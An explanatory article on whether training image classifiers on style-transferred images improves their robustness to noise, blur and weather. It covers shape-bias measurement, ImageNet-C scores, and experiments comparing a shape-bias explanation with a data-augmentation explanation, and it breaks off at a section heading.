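# Why training on stylized images makes image classifiers more robust to noise, blur and weather

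## Stylized images, shape bias scores and corruption benchmarks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which process the picture through layers of small filters that respond to local patterns. Researchers commonly train them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A network with high accuracy on clean photographs can still make many errors when the picture is noisy, out of focus or full of snow. These degradations are called common corruptions, as distinct from adversarial ones, which are small changes that an attacker computes to fool a particular network.

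In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues in Tübingen (2018) repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Networks trained on both the repainted and the original images made fewer errors on corrupted images. Training on the repainted images also made networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and the group attributed the improvement to this shift. Other researchers doubt that explanation, and much of the disagreement depends on how the stylized images are made and what the usual scores measure.

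### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues use the word "cues" for the properties of an object that are evidence of its class, such as its outline or its skin. Their standard example of a conflict between cues is a photograph of a cat whose fur has been replaced with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, with the outline, ears and legs left where they were. People will answer "cat" or "elephant" depending on whether they go by the outline or the skin.

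Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, as in a patch of elephant skin. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette, such as the line of a cat's jaw. The distinction depends on scale, so a picture crammed with bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. They used such pictures as their bottle texture.

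In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture agree, since an animal shaped like a cat also has cat fur. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore cannot show which cue a network uses. Testing this requires images altered so that the two cues no longer agree.

### Style transfer and AdaIN

Style transfer automatically separates an image's content from its style. It redraws one image, the content, with the colours, strokes and surface patterns of another, the style. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced the neural version, which uses the feature maps of a network already trained to recognise objects. A feature map records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. The method represents content by the feature maps of a higher layer, which fix what is where in the scene without fixing the exact pixels. It represents style by the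 correlations between filters, summed over all positions. The sum discards location, so it can show that blue tends to occur together with swirls, but not where the swirls are.

Gatys and colleagues combine a photograph with a painting by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the content matches the photograph and the style matches the painting. Usually no image matches both perfectly, so they weight content against style, and they concede that the two cannot be completely separated.

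In *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, Huang and Belongie (2017) timed the procedure at about 14 seconds for an image 256 pixels wide. At that rate, stylizing all of ImageNet would take one graphics card about seven months. Their own method, AdaIN, took 0.027 seconds per image, which reduces the total to about ten hours.

AdaIN gets its speed by skipping the search over pixels. An encoder, consisting of the first few layers of a ready-trained network called VGG-19, converts both the photograph and the painting into feature maps. Call the photograph's features $c$ and the painting's features $s$. For each feature map separately, the method computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions, and then applies

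$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\cdot\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

The fraction removes the photograph's mean and standard deviation, and the remaining terms put in the painting's. Suppose one filter responds to the photograph with the values 2, 4, 4, 2 at four positions, which have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the same filter's responses to the painting have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the output is 8, 12, 12, 8. The high and low values stay in the same positions, which preserves the photograph's layout, but their level and contrast now come from the painting. Huang and Belongie give the example of a filter that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes produces a high average response, and AdaIN gives the photograph's features that same average without changing their spatial arrangement.

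A decoder, which is a second network, then turns the altered feature maps back into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, penalising outputs whose features strayed from the AdaIN target or whose means and spreads strayed from the painting's. They also added a dial for strength. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder, $x$ for the photograph and $p$ for the painting, the finished picture is

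$$T(x,p,\alpha)=g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(x),f(p))\big)$$

The decoder receives only restyled features at $\alpha=1$ and only the photograph's own features at $\alpha=0$. Even at $\alpha=0$, the output differs slightly from the original because the photograph still passes through the encoder and decoder, so Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, describe it as a reconstruction. To isolate the effect of style, a stylized picture should be compared with this reconstruction rather than with the original photograph.

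### How Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by applying AdaIN at full strength, $\alpha=1$, to ImageNet's training and validation images, keeping each image's label. The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a collection of 79,434 paintings on Kaggle. For each photograph, they drew a painting at random, with replacement, from those at least 224 by 224 pixels in size, and cropped it to a square.

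With 1.3 million photographs and fewer than 80,000 paintings, each painting supplied the style for about sixteen or more photographs on average, generally of unrelated things. A teapot and a scorpion may have the same brushwork. The surface texture of a stylized image is therefore almost useless for identifying its class, while the larger contours mostly remain. Geirhos writes in the public code repository, *Stylized ImageNet*, that global shape "more or less" survives. Geirhos also recommends the data set there as a drop-in replacement for ImageNet, since one can train the same network with the same settings and change only the images. To train on both sets jointly, Geirhos and colleagues combined them into one set twice the size.

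Stylized-ImageNet contains one stylized version of each photograph. A network trained on it for sixty passes sees the same version of each photograph sixty times, so the variety comes from the differences between pictures. Siedel and colleagues later restyled pictures during training, using styles from a pool of 1,000 paintings, so that a photograph's appearance changes from one pass to the next. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) work on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They divide each picture into random cells, each of which can take its style from a different painting. "Stylized training" covers all of these methods, though they differ in how much variety they supply.

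### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, such as the cat in elephant skin, to test whether a network relies on shape or texture. They chose 16 everyday categories, including airplane, bottle, clock, elephant and truck. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on a white background for the shapes, ten per category, and 48 pictures for the textures, three per category. They kept only source pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly, since a texture that no network recognises would be a poor test against shape.

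They then merged shapes and textures with the slow iterative method of Gatys and colleagues. They avoided AdaIN because it had produced the training images, and a network might have done well on the test merely by getting used to its quirks. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories coincide, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, so there is no conflict between shape and texture. They excluded those images, which left 1,200 for the analysis.

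A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so the experimenters map its answers onto the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as cat. Every answer then matches the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one or the other:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

This fraction excludes images that a network assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class. The shape count, $N_{\text{shape}}$, is the number of images that received the shape label, regardless of how the network labeled the others.

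Shape bias and the share of all images given the shape label can disagree about which of two networks is more shape-based. Suppose network A gives the shape label to 300 of the 1,200 images, the texture label to 100, and some other label to the remaining 800. Its shape bias is 300/400, or 75%. Network B gives the shape label to 480 images, the texture label to 420, and some other label to 300, so its shape bias is 480/900, or about 53%. B has the lower shape bias, but it identified the correct shape in 180 more images. A is more shape-based if we mean how often shape prevails when the network picks up one of the two cues, while B is more shape-based if we mean how often the network identifies the shape across all the images.

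A network's shape bias can rise without it getting any better at using shape. Suppose that A, before some change in its training, had given 300 shape answers and 300 texture answers. Its shape bias would have risen from 50% to 75% only because its texture answers fell from 300 to 100. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. The paper also objects to the test images.

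Papers report different measures, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report both shape bias and shape match, which is the shape count as a percentage of all the images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, use counts. They trained most of their networks on only 20 ImageNet classes, and 400 of the cue-conflict images have a shape label among those 20. Only 100 of those images also have a texture label among the 20. On the other 300, a network cannot give the texture answer, so a ratio would be meaningless and a count out of 400 is about the best measure available. Papers that report the ratio may also calculate it differently. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet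 yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), the overall figure is normally the median of the shape biases for the separate categories, which may differ from the ratio over all images pooled.

### ImageNet-C and its scores

The standard test of robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by degrading ImageNet's validation photographs with software. It has 15 corruptions:

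- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to extreme, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data. Training on other distortions, including stylization, is allowed.

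Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale the errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{k,v}$ for a network's error rate on corruption $k$ at severity $v$. The corruption error and its mean over the 15 corruptions, the mCE, are

$$\mathrm{CE}_k=\frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5}E_{k,v}}{\sum_{v=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{k,v}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_k$$

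Papers print the result as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

The mCE mixes together two things, how good the network was to begin with and how much it loses. Relative mCE separates out the loss by subtracting the clean error, the error rate on undegraded photographs, at every severity:

$$\text{relative CE}_k=\frac{\sum_{v=1}^{5}\left(E_{k,v}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{k,v}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

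Averaging this over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE.

Mean corruption accuracy, or mCA, is simpler. Mummadi and colleagues use it, and it is the plain average of accuracy over all corruptions and severities, with no AlexNet in it:

$$\mathrm{mCA}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\sum_{v=1}^{5}\left(1-E_{k,v}\right)$$

The scores can diverge. As an invented example, suppose there is one corruption at one severity, and three networks have the following error rates.

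| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | mCE | Relative mCE | mCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 80% | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Network P | 50% | 60% | 75 | 25 | 40% |
| Network Q | 20% | 52% | 65 | 80 | 48% |

Network P is a mediocre classifier, but corruption lowers its accuracy by only ten points. Q is much more accurate on clean images and loses 32 points, yet it has the better mCE and mCA because it started so far ahead. Q would be the better choice for classifying images of a foggy road, but P is more informative about whether a kind of training protects a network from fog. This distinction matters for stylized training because a network trained only on stylized images may well be less accurate on ordinary ones.

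Relative mCE can also mislead, and it means little without the classifier's clean accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, a perfect score.

mCE and mCA are also not interchangeable. mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, which averages 56.5% on brightness changes and 92.3% on impulse noise. A point of error on brightness therefore has about 1.6 times the weight of a point on impulse noise. If a network gains five points of accuracy on brightness and loses five on impulse noise, its mCA stays the same, but its mCE improves by about 0.2. This effect is small, but so are some differences between training methods. mCA also depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gives 5% accuracy on a 20-class test and 0.1% on the full thousand classes, so mCA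 scores from the two tests can't be compared directly.

### Two ways the effects could be connected

Suppose that stylized training raises a network's shape bias and its corruption accuracy together. Two quite different arrangements would produce that pattern.

Training on stylized images may improve robustness by increasing shape bias. Repainting makes texture useless as a guide to the class, so the network comes to rely on shape, and noise and snow spoil contours less easily than textures. Alternatively, stylization may raise shape bias and robustness separately. In that case, repainting exposes the network to so many different appearances that it learns features which survive corruption, whether or not they have anything to do with shape. Mummadi and colleagues raise this second possibility. They argue that a joint rise in shape bias and corruption robustness establishes only a correlation,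 and that stylization may work as data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images for variety, with shape bias as a byproduct.

Comparing networks trained on stylized images with ordinary ones cannot show whether stylization improves robustness by increasing shape bias (the chain) or affects the two separately (the fork). Both explanations predict that shape bias and corruption accuracy will rise and fall together as the amount of stylization changes. Testing them requires changing shape bias by some other means. One candidate is training on edge maps, which are black-and-white images that keep only the contours of a photograph and so contain hardly any texture to learn. If such training raised a network's shape bias from 20% to 60% without any stylized images, the chain predicts that corruption accuracy would also rise, by about as much as when stylization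 produced the same 60%, while the fork predicts that it would not change.

The reverse experiment would train on stylized images while keeping shape bias at 20% by some other means. Robustness should then stay the same if the chain is right and improve by the full amount if the fork is right. Only part of the benefit may come through shape bias, in which case changing shape bias alone should produce part of the gain.

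These predictions are hard to test cleanly because whatever replaces stylization may affect robustness in its own way. Edge maps look nothing like photographs, so training on them could harm a network's handling of photographs enough to hide a real benefit from shape. Training on blurred pictures could make a network better at blurred test pictures simply through practice, and the improvement might be wrongly attributed to a rise in shape bias. An intervention could also raise the shape bias ratio only by eliminating texture answers. The network would then use shape no more than before, so its failure to become robust would be poor evidence against the chain.

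## The case that reliance on shape causes the robustness

Geirhos and colleagues argue that stylized training makes networks more robust by making them rely on shape. They reason that noise, rain and snow easily disturb local texture, while an object's shape stays relatively stable. For example, a cat's fur appears as a pattern of strokes a few pixels wide, which random bright and dark pixels can hide, but the same pixels leave the outline of the ears, back and tail roughly unchanged. A network that identifies cats by their fur should therefore fail in snow well before one that identifies them by their outline.

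People recognise distorted pictures better than standard networks trained on ImageNet do, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because people rely on shape. The group showed the cue-conflict images to ten observers for 200 milliseconds each and told them only to click on the category they saw. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Another ten observers, told to ignore the shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks mostly favoured texture, with shape biases of 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers), 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. This is weak evidence about networks, because people differ from a ResNet-50 in many other ways, and any of them might account for the robustness.

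The breadth of the improvement is a better argument. In 2018, the group found that a network trained on particular distortions generally gains no protection against others. Stylized-ImageNet contains no deliberately added noise, snow or JPEG damage. If training on it still helps with most of these, the network can't have improved by practicing on the test distortions. It must have learned something more general, and reliance on shape is an obvious candidate.

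The group put the causal claim most bluntly in the title of a 2019 abstract, *Inducing a human-like shape bias leads to emergent human-level distortion robustness*. According to the abstract, inducing such a bias in networks "makes them inherently robust against many distortions". The group also reports that networks cope with new distortions worse than people do, even after training on many types of distortion. This is partial evidence against the view that variety in the training images is enough to make networks robust. It is only partial because even a long list of distortions may offer much less variety than tens of thousands of paintings.

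### Whether stylized training teaches shape

If texture were still enough to solve the task, stylized training could not force a network to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether texture is enough with BagNets, which are built like a ResNet-50 except that each unit can use at most a small square patch of the picture. A BagNet can detect fur or an eye, but it cannot use the position of the eye relative to the tail. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked guesses.

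| Network | Largest usable patch | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A network restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels reaches 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which suggests that standard networks end up relying on texture because it is nearly sufficient. With the same restriction, accuracy on stylized images is very low. The group concludes that Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture cues and forces a network to combine information from distant parts of the image.

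"Removes" is a little strong, because BagNet-33 gets almost half the stylized images right using patches that each cover only about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image. Such a patch may contain a piece of contour, so the network may not be recognizing texture, but local information clearly remains useful. The control also tests only what the training task requires, so we can't tell from it which cues the network later uses on a noisy photograph.

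The cue-conflict test measures whether a network classifies an image by shape or by texture when the two conflict. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% and shifted AlexNet and VGG-16 in the same direction. To check that style transfer alone had not produced the result, the researchers made a second set of conflicting images by cutting pictures of texture to the silhouette of another object. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images again classified by shape more often than the standard one. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because they separate the two cues less cleanly.

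A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet gets only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on stylized images, whereas one trained on stylized images gets 82.6% on ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. This evidence is weaker because, according to the appendix, the networks trained on stylized images started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet, although sixty passes through Stylized-ImageNet may have overwritten most of what those weights contained.

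### Distorted photographs and ImageNet-C

To test the second step, from shape to robustness, Geirhos and colleagues first used distortions they could strengthen gradually: uniform noise, reduced contrast, high-pass filtering (which keeps fine detail and discards broad areas of light and dark), low-pass filtering, phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image) and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which displaces parts of the picture as rippled glass might. They had human results for the same images.

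The stylized ResNet-50 was a few points less accurate than the standard network on undistorted pictures. As the distortions grew stronger, it overtook the standard network on every type except low-pass filtering, and it approached human accuracy. This is close to what the chain predicts, since a network that was simply better overall would also have been more accurate on the undistorted pictures.

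ImageNet-C gives a more awkward picture. Hendrycks supplied the scores for ResNet-50 under four training regimes.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.72% | 73.8 |

Joint training lowers mCE by 7.4 points and reduces error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, but it also lowers clean accuracy by about one and a half points. Further training on photographs alone raises clean accuracy slightly above its original level, but shrinks the mCE improvement to 2.9 points. The shape account can explain this loss of robustness, since ordinary photographs reward texture again, but the loss would be equally expected if the network were forgetting the more varied pictures.

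The baseline is a ready-made ResNet-50, while the jointly trained network started from ImageNet weights and was then trained for another 45 passes through a data set twice the size. This longer training could explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a gain this broad.

### The most shape-biased network has an ordinary mCE

If shape bias causes robustness, the network with a shape bias of 81% should be the most robust of the four. Its mCE is 77.3, slightly worse than the baseline's 76.7. The results are similar in object detection, where a system must draw a box around each object. Geirhos and colleagues expected shape to help with this task because the boxes follow objects' outlines. On the Pascal VOC test, a detector built on the standard network scores 70.7, one built on the stylized network 70.6, and one built on the jointly trained network 74.0. In both cases, the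 benefit appears when a network trains on photographs and stylized images together, but not when it trains on stylized images alone, which push it hardest towards shape.

A defender of the chain can reply that the stylized network's accuracy on clean photographs is 16 points lower, so reaching the same mCE means that corruption harmed it less. To test this, one can multiply each network's error score on a corruption by AlexNet's error on it, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published. This gives the raw error rates, and the mCA in the next table is the average of the corresponding accuracies.

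| Training images | Clean accuracy | mCA | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 39.2% | 37 | 51% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 39.4% | 21 | 65% |
| Both together | 74.6% | 45.2% | 29 | 61% |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 41.5% | 35 | 54% |

The reply is right about the arithmetic. The standard network loses 37 points of accuracy to corruption, and the stylized one loses 21. Relative mCE is also lower for the stylized network, at about 59 compared with 105. A poor classifier has less accuracy to lose, which could make the stylized network look more robust than it is, but that network also keeps a larger share of its accuracy. Both networks perform far better than random guessing.

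Still, a network can lose less accuracy to corruption simply because it was less accurate on clean images. Imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 390 are so easy that both networks recognise them even when corrupted. The standard network recognises another 370 when they are clean, and the stylized network another 210, but neither recognises any of these once they are corrupted. Corruption then lowers the standard network's accuracy by 37 percentage points and the stylized network's by only 21, although both recognise the same 390 corrupted photographs.

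The stylized network makes fewer errors than the network trained on ordinary photographs on ten of the fifteen corruptions, including snow and all three kinds of noise, even though it makes more errors on clean photographs. For those ten, the argument that shape causes robustness does not depend on relative scores. Higher error rates on the other five cancel the gain in the average, and the general claim that shape is stable under corruption does not explain why the stylized network does worse on them.

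The jointly trained network avoids the problem of the low starting point, since its clean accuracy is close to the baseline's and its accuracy on corrupted images is six points higher. It is good evidence that stylized training helps, but less complete evidence that shape bias is the reason. Geirhos and colleagues give no shape bias for this network or for the fine-tuned one, even though they named the latter "Shape-ResNet". The paper therefore has no measurement of how much the most robust network in the comparison relies on shape.

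Comparing architectures does not support the causal chain either. AlexNet has almost twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but a far worse mCE. This comparison is limited, because AlexNet is an older and weaker network. But it does show that ranking different networks by shape bias does not rank them by robustness, so the claim has to be about changing the shape bias of a given network while holding everything else fixed.

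### What the Tübingen group found later

Two years later, several of the same researchers compared 52 networks with human observers on 17 sets of altered images in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). They write that the biggest effect on robustness "simply comes from training on larger datasets", and they no longer present shape as the main cause. The larger datasets had between 14 million and 940 million images, compared with 1.3 million in ImageNet.

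The paper contains a result that is hard to reconcile with Geirhos and colleagues' 2019 claim that a higher shape bias makes networks more robust. Five of the networks were ResNet-50s with different strengths of adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it. Stronger adversarial training went with higher shape bias, without exception, but also with greater vulnerability to random image degradations. Geirhos and colleagues describe the shape bias as a silver lining to the poor robustness.

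The part of the original argument based on humans also looks weaker after this study. The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, although none had matched human shape bias. Observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so people might do better with more time. Even so, a network evidently does not need as strong a preference for shape as people have to reach human accuracy on distorted images.

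Some of the 2021 results are still consistent with the idea that reliance on shape causes the robustness. Vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly instead of building up from small filters, had both a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks and better accuracy on altered images. Other results point to training data as the explanation. Three networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, did unusually well on noisy and low-contrast images. The group attributed this to the altered copies of images used in training, because ordinary supervised networks trained with the same alterations did just as well. The paper does not combine these findings into a revised account of Stylized-ImageNet.

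### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have built new methods on the original reasoning. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) call reliance on local texture a key reason why networks are fragile. They worked with CIFAR-10, which contains 32-pixel-wide pictures in ten classes, and tested on CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart to ImageNet-C. One of their methods penalises a network when its early layers respond differently to a picture and to a blurred copy. Another makes the network's internal representations of pictures from the same class more similar, on the theory that members of a class share a shape more reliably than a texture.

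The gains are small. Average accuracy on corrupted images rises from 68.33% to 68.60% with the blurring method and to 69.13% with the other. The second method raises clean accuracy more, by 1.37 points, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widens slightly. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, which they leave to future work, and they acknowledge that the network may have learned to use backgrounds or other accidental regularities.

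*ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) builds reliance on shape into the network instead of the training procedure. It adds a second stream alongside an ordinary ResNet, starting with edge filters in 16 orientations. These filters stay fixed during training, so they cannot learn to detect texture. Later layers spread the edge signals to neighbouring positions, which is meant to close gaps where corruption has broken a contour, and the two streams merge near the end. With training on clean images only, the design raises mCA on CIFAR-10-C from 70.16% to 75.97% for the smaller of two ResNets and from 69.01% to 74.83% for the larger. On CIFAR-100-C, which is harder and has a hundred classes, the gains are 2.32 and 6.18 percentage points respectively.

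These substantial improvements required no stylized images. Patel and colleagues argue that the largest occur where corruption destroys local appearance but leaves coarse shape recoverable, as would be expected of a network that relies less on texture. However, they report no shape bias score. Their design also removes the deepest stage of the ordinary ResNet, and they concede that they have not separated the effect of this removal from that of the edge filters. This seems to matter, because networks with the same shortened trunk that used the edge stream only to strengthen or weaken ordinary features reached about 72%, some two points above the full ResNet. The rest of the gain came with merging the streams, which adds both the edge features and some extra layers. This study and the previous one both come from the University of South Dakota and share an author, so they are not fully independent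 evidence for the theory.

Hamscher and colleagues measured both shape bias and corruption robustness in segmentation networks trained on street scenes. Their robustness score divides a network's average performance on corrupted images by its performance on clean ones, so, like relative mCE, it can improve just because the network does worse on clean images. Stylized training raised the score from 27.08 to 53.91 for a convolutional network and from 32.54 to 57.80 for a transformer. They conclude that shape bias correlates with corruption robustness in networks trained on stylized images, but note that training on edge maps has raised shape bias without improving robustness.

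Shape bias and robustness appear correlated for the transformer, since repainting with one or four styles per image gave the best results on both measures. The convolutional network's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that shape bias causes robustness. Repainting each image in a single style increased the network's shape bias by more than 30 percentage points but left its robustness about the same. Robustness rose as each image received more styles, up to sixteen, although shape bias peaked at four.

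## The case that stylization works as data augmentation

The result Hamscher and colleagues found for their convolutional network is easier to understand if a network's protection comes from variety. Mummadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it does, and they call the rise in shape bias "only a byproduct" of strong data augmentation.

Ordinary augmentation flips a photograph of a teapot, crops it or shifts its colours, and keeps the label "teapot". A network that sees many such copies cannot rely on the spout pointing left. Stylization changes colour, contrast, grain and fine pattern all at once, and differently for each picture, so features that depend on particular values of these no longer reliably indicate the class. Fog also changes contrast, and noise changes grain. A network whose features still work after stylization should therefore cope better with both, even if it has never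 seen either. Those features may include contours, rough arrangements of light and dark, and patterns too coarse for brushwork to cover, but the argument does not depend on which they are.

Stylization could be a form of data augmentation and still improve robustness by increasing shape bias. *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (2019) had already suggested randomly restyling pictures during training as a type of augmentation to increase shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the robustness does not come from the shape bias. They add the condition that the altered pictures must stay "close enough to the data manifold", meaning the range of pictures that resemble real photographs.

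They presented the work at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). evanzd's *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data* lists the four reviewers' ratings as 6, 7, 9 and 6. Their average was 7, while ratings across the conference centred on about 5.4.

### How the experiment separates shape from style

Mummadi and colleagues built training sets that separate the loss of useful texture from the gain in variety. They used 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 25,784 training photographs and 1,000 validation photographs. The small scale let them train many networks on limited hardware.

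They combined photographs, edge maps and style transfer. To make the edge maps, they used a pretrained edge detector to draw the contours in each photograph in shades of grey, then turned every pixel black or white depending on which side of the middle brightness it fell. They could then apply a painting's style to the edge map, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with photographs. The resulting stylized edge map has varied colours and brushwork but none of the photograph's own texture.

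To put the photograph's texture back, they averaged the two pictures pixel by pixel. With $w$ for the weight of the photograph,

$$I_{\text{blend}}=(1-w)\,I_{\text{stylized edges}}+w\,I_{\text{photo}}$$

The main experiment uses $w=0.5$. A pixel with brightness 200 in the stylized edge map and 100 in the photograph becomes 150, so both pictures remain visible at half strength.

The classifiers were all ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of ResNet-50. One trained on photographs alone for 100 passes over the data. Each of the others pretrained for 75 passes on one kind of altered image, then fine-tuned for another 75 on equal numbers of altered images and photographs, with the first convolutional layer frozen after pretraining. One of these networks switched from edge maps in pretraining to stylized images in fine-tuning.

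The different kinds of training images were equal in number but not always weighted equally. Edge maps, stylized or not, look so unlike photographs that training on both at once lowered accuracy on photographs. Mummadi and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on edge maps by 0.01 during fine-tuning, so a mistake on an edge map counted one hundredth as much as a mistake on a photograph. Stylized photographs did not cause this problem and kept their full weight.

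All the ResNet-18s reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so their mCA scores can be compared directly. A network with an mCA of 77% lost about ten points to corruption, and one with 62% lost 25. The scores of Geirhos and colleagues were hard to interpret because their networks had unequal starting points. Results in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) show how unequal clean accuracy can mislead. Adding grid-warped copies of the training pictures raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs from 89.06% to 94.92% and its average accuracy on altered images from 38.85% to 42.98%. The network may simply have become a better classifier, without resisting the alterations any better than before.

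### The two comparisons that carry the argument

The table gives the main results. The shape and texture columns count answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose labels are both among the 20 classes.

| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | mCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, photographs only (IN) | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| Stylized photographs (SIN) | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps (E) | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
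| Stylized edge maps (SE) | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs (E-SIN) | 62 | 5 | 71.55% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs (SE+IN) | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |

Edge maps contain contours but no styles, so training on them should increase reliance on shape without adding variety of appearance. Shape answers rose from 11 for the photo network to 46 for the edge network. Training on stylized photographs raised them only to 34, but mCA went up by 13 points. If the extra shape answers had produced that gain, the edge network should have gained at least as much and scored about 78% or better. It scored 62.01%, a little below the photo network.

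By contrast, the blended network gave 12 fewer shape answers and 11 more texture answers than the stylized network. If the shape account is right, it should be less robust, but its mCA is 1.3 points higher. That difference is small, about 13 photographs in 1,000, and the table gives one figure per network with no spread over repeated runs. The blended network may therefore not be better, but the argument only requires it to be about as good.

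Both comparisons give the same result if shape bias is used instead of the shape count. By that ratio, the edge network scores 75% and the photo network 22%, while the stylized network scores 94% and the blended one 63%. The edge network ranks above the stylized one only by shape count, so the case is safer if it doesn't rely on that ranking.

Mummadi and colleagues also measured reliance on shape by patch shuffling, which means cutting a photograph into a grid and rearranging the pieces. They used 644 validation photographs that all the networks they were comparing had classified correctly. With 64 pieces, the photo network still recognised 31.21% of the pictures, the stylized network 18.48% and the edge network 11.18%. Guessing would give 5%. The edge network depends most on having the parts of an object in the right places, or at least on contours that run unbroken across the cuts. So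 its high shape count is not just caused by something peculiar to the cue-conflict images.

Training time probably doesn't explain the results either. The stylized network trained longer than the photo network, but the edge network trained as long as the stylized one and gained no robustness.

The edge networks appear to have had an extra component that the photo network in the table lacked. This component randomly alters the statistics of the network's features when it processes photographs. In their conference slides, Mummadi and colleagues give the photo network's score with this component as 69.39%. Against that figure, the edge network does 7.4 points worse instead of 2.7, which is harder to reconcile with the shape account. But the stylized edge maps' gain over photographs also shrinks, from seven points to 2.4.

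### Varying the blend and the source of styles

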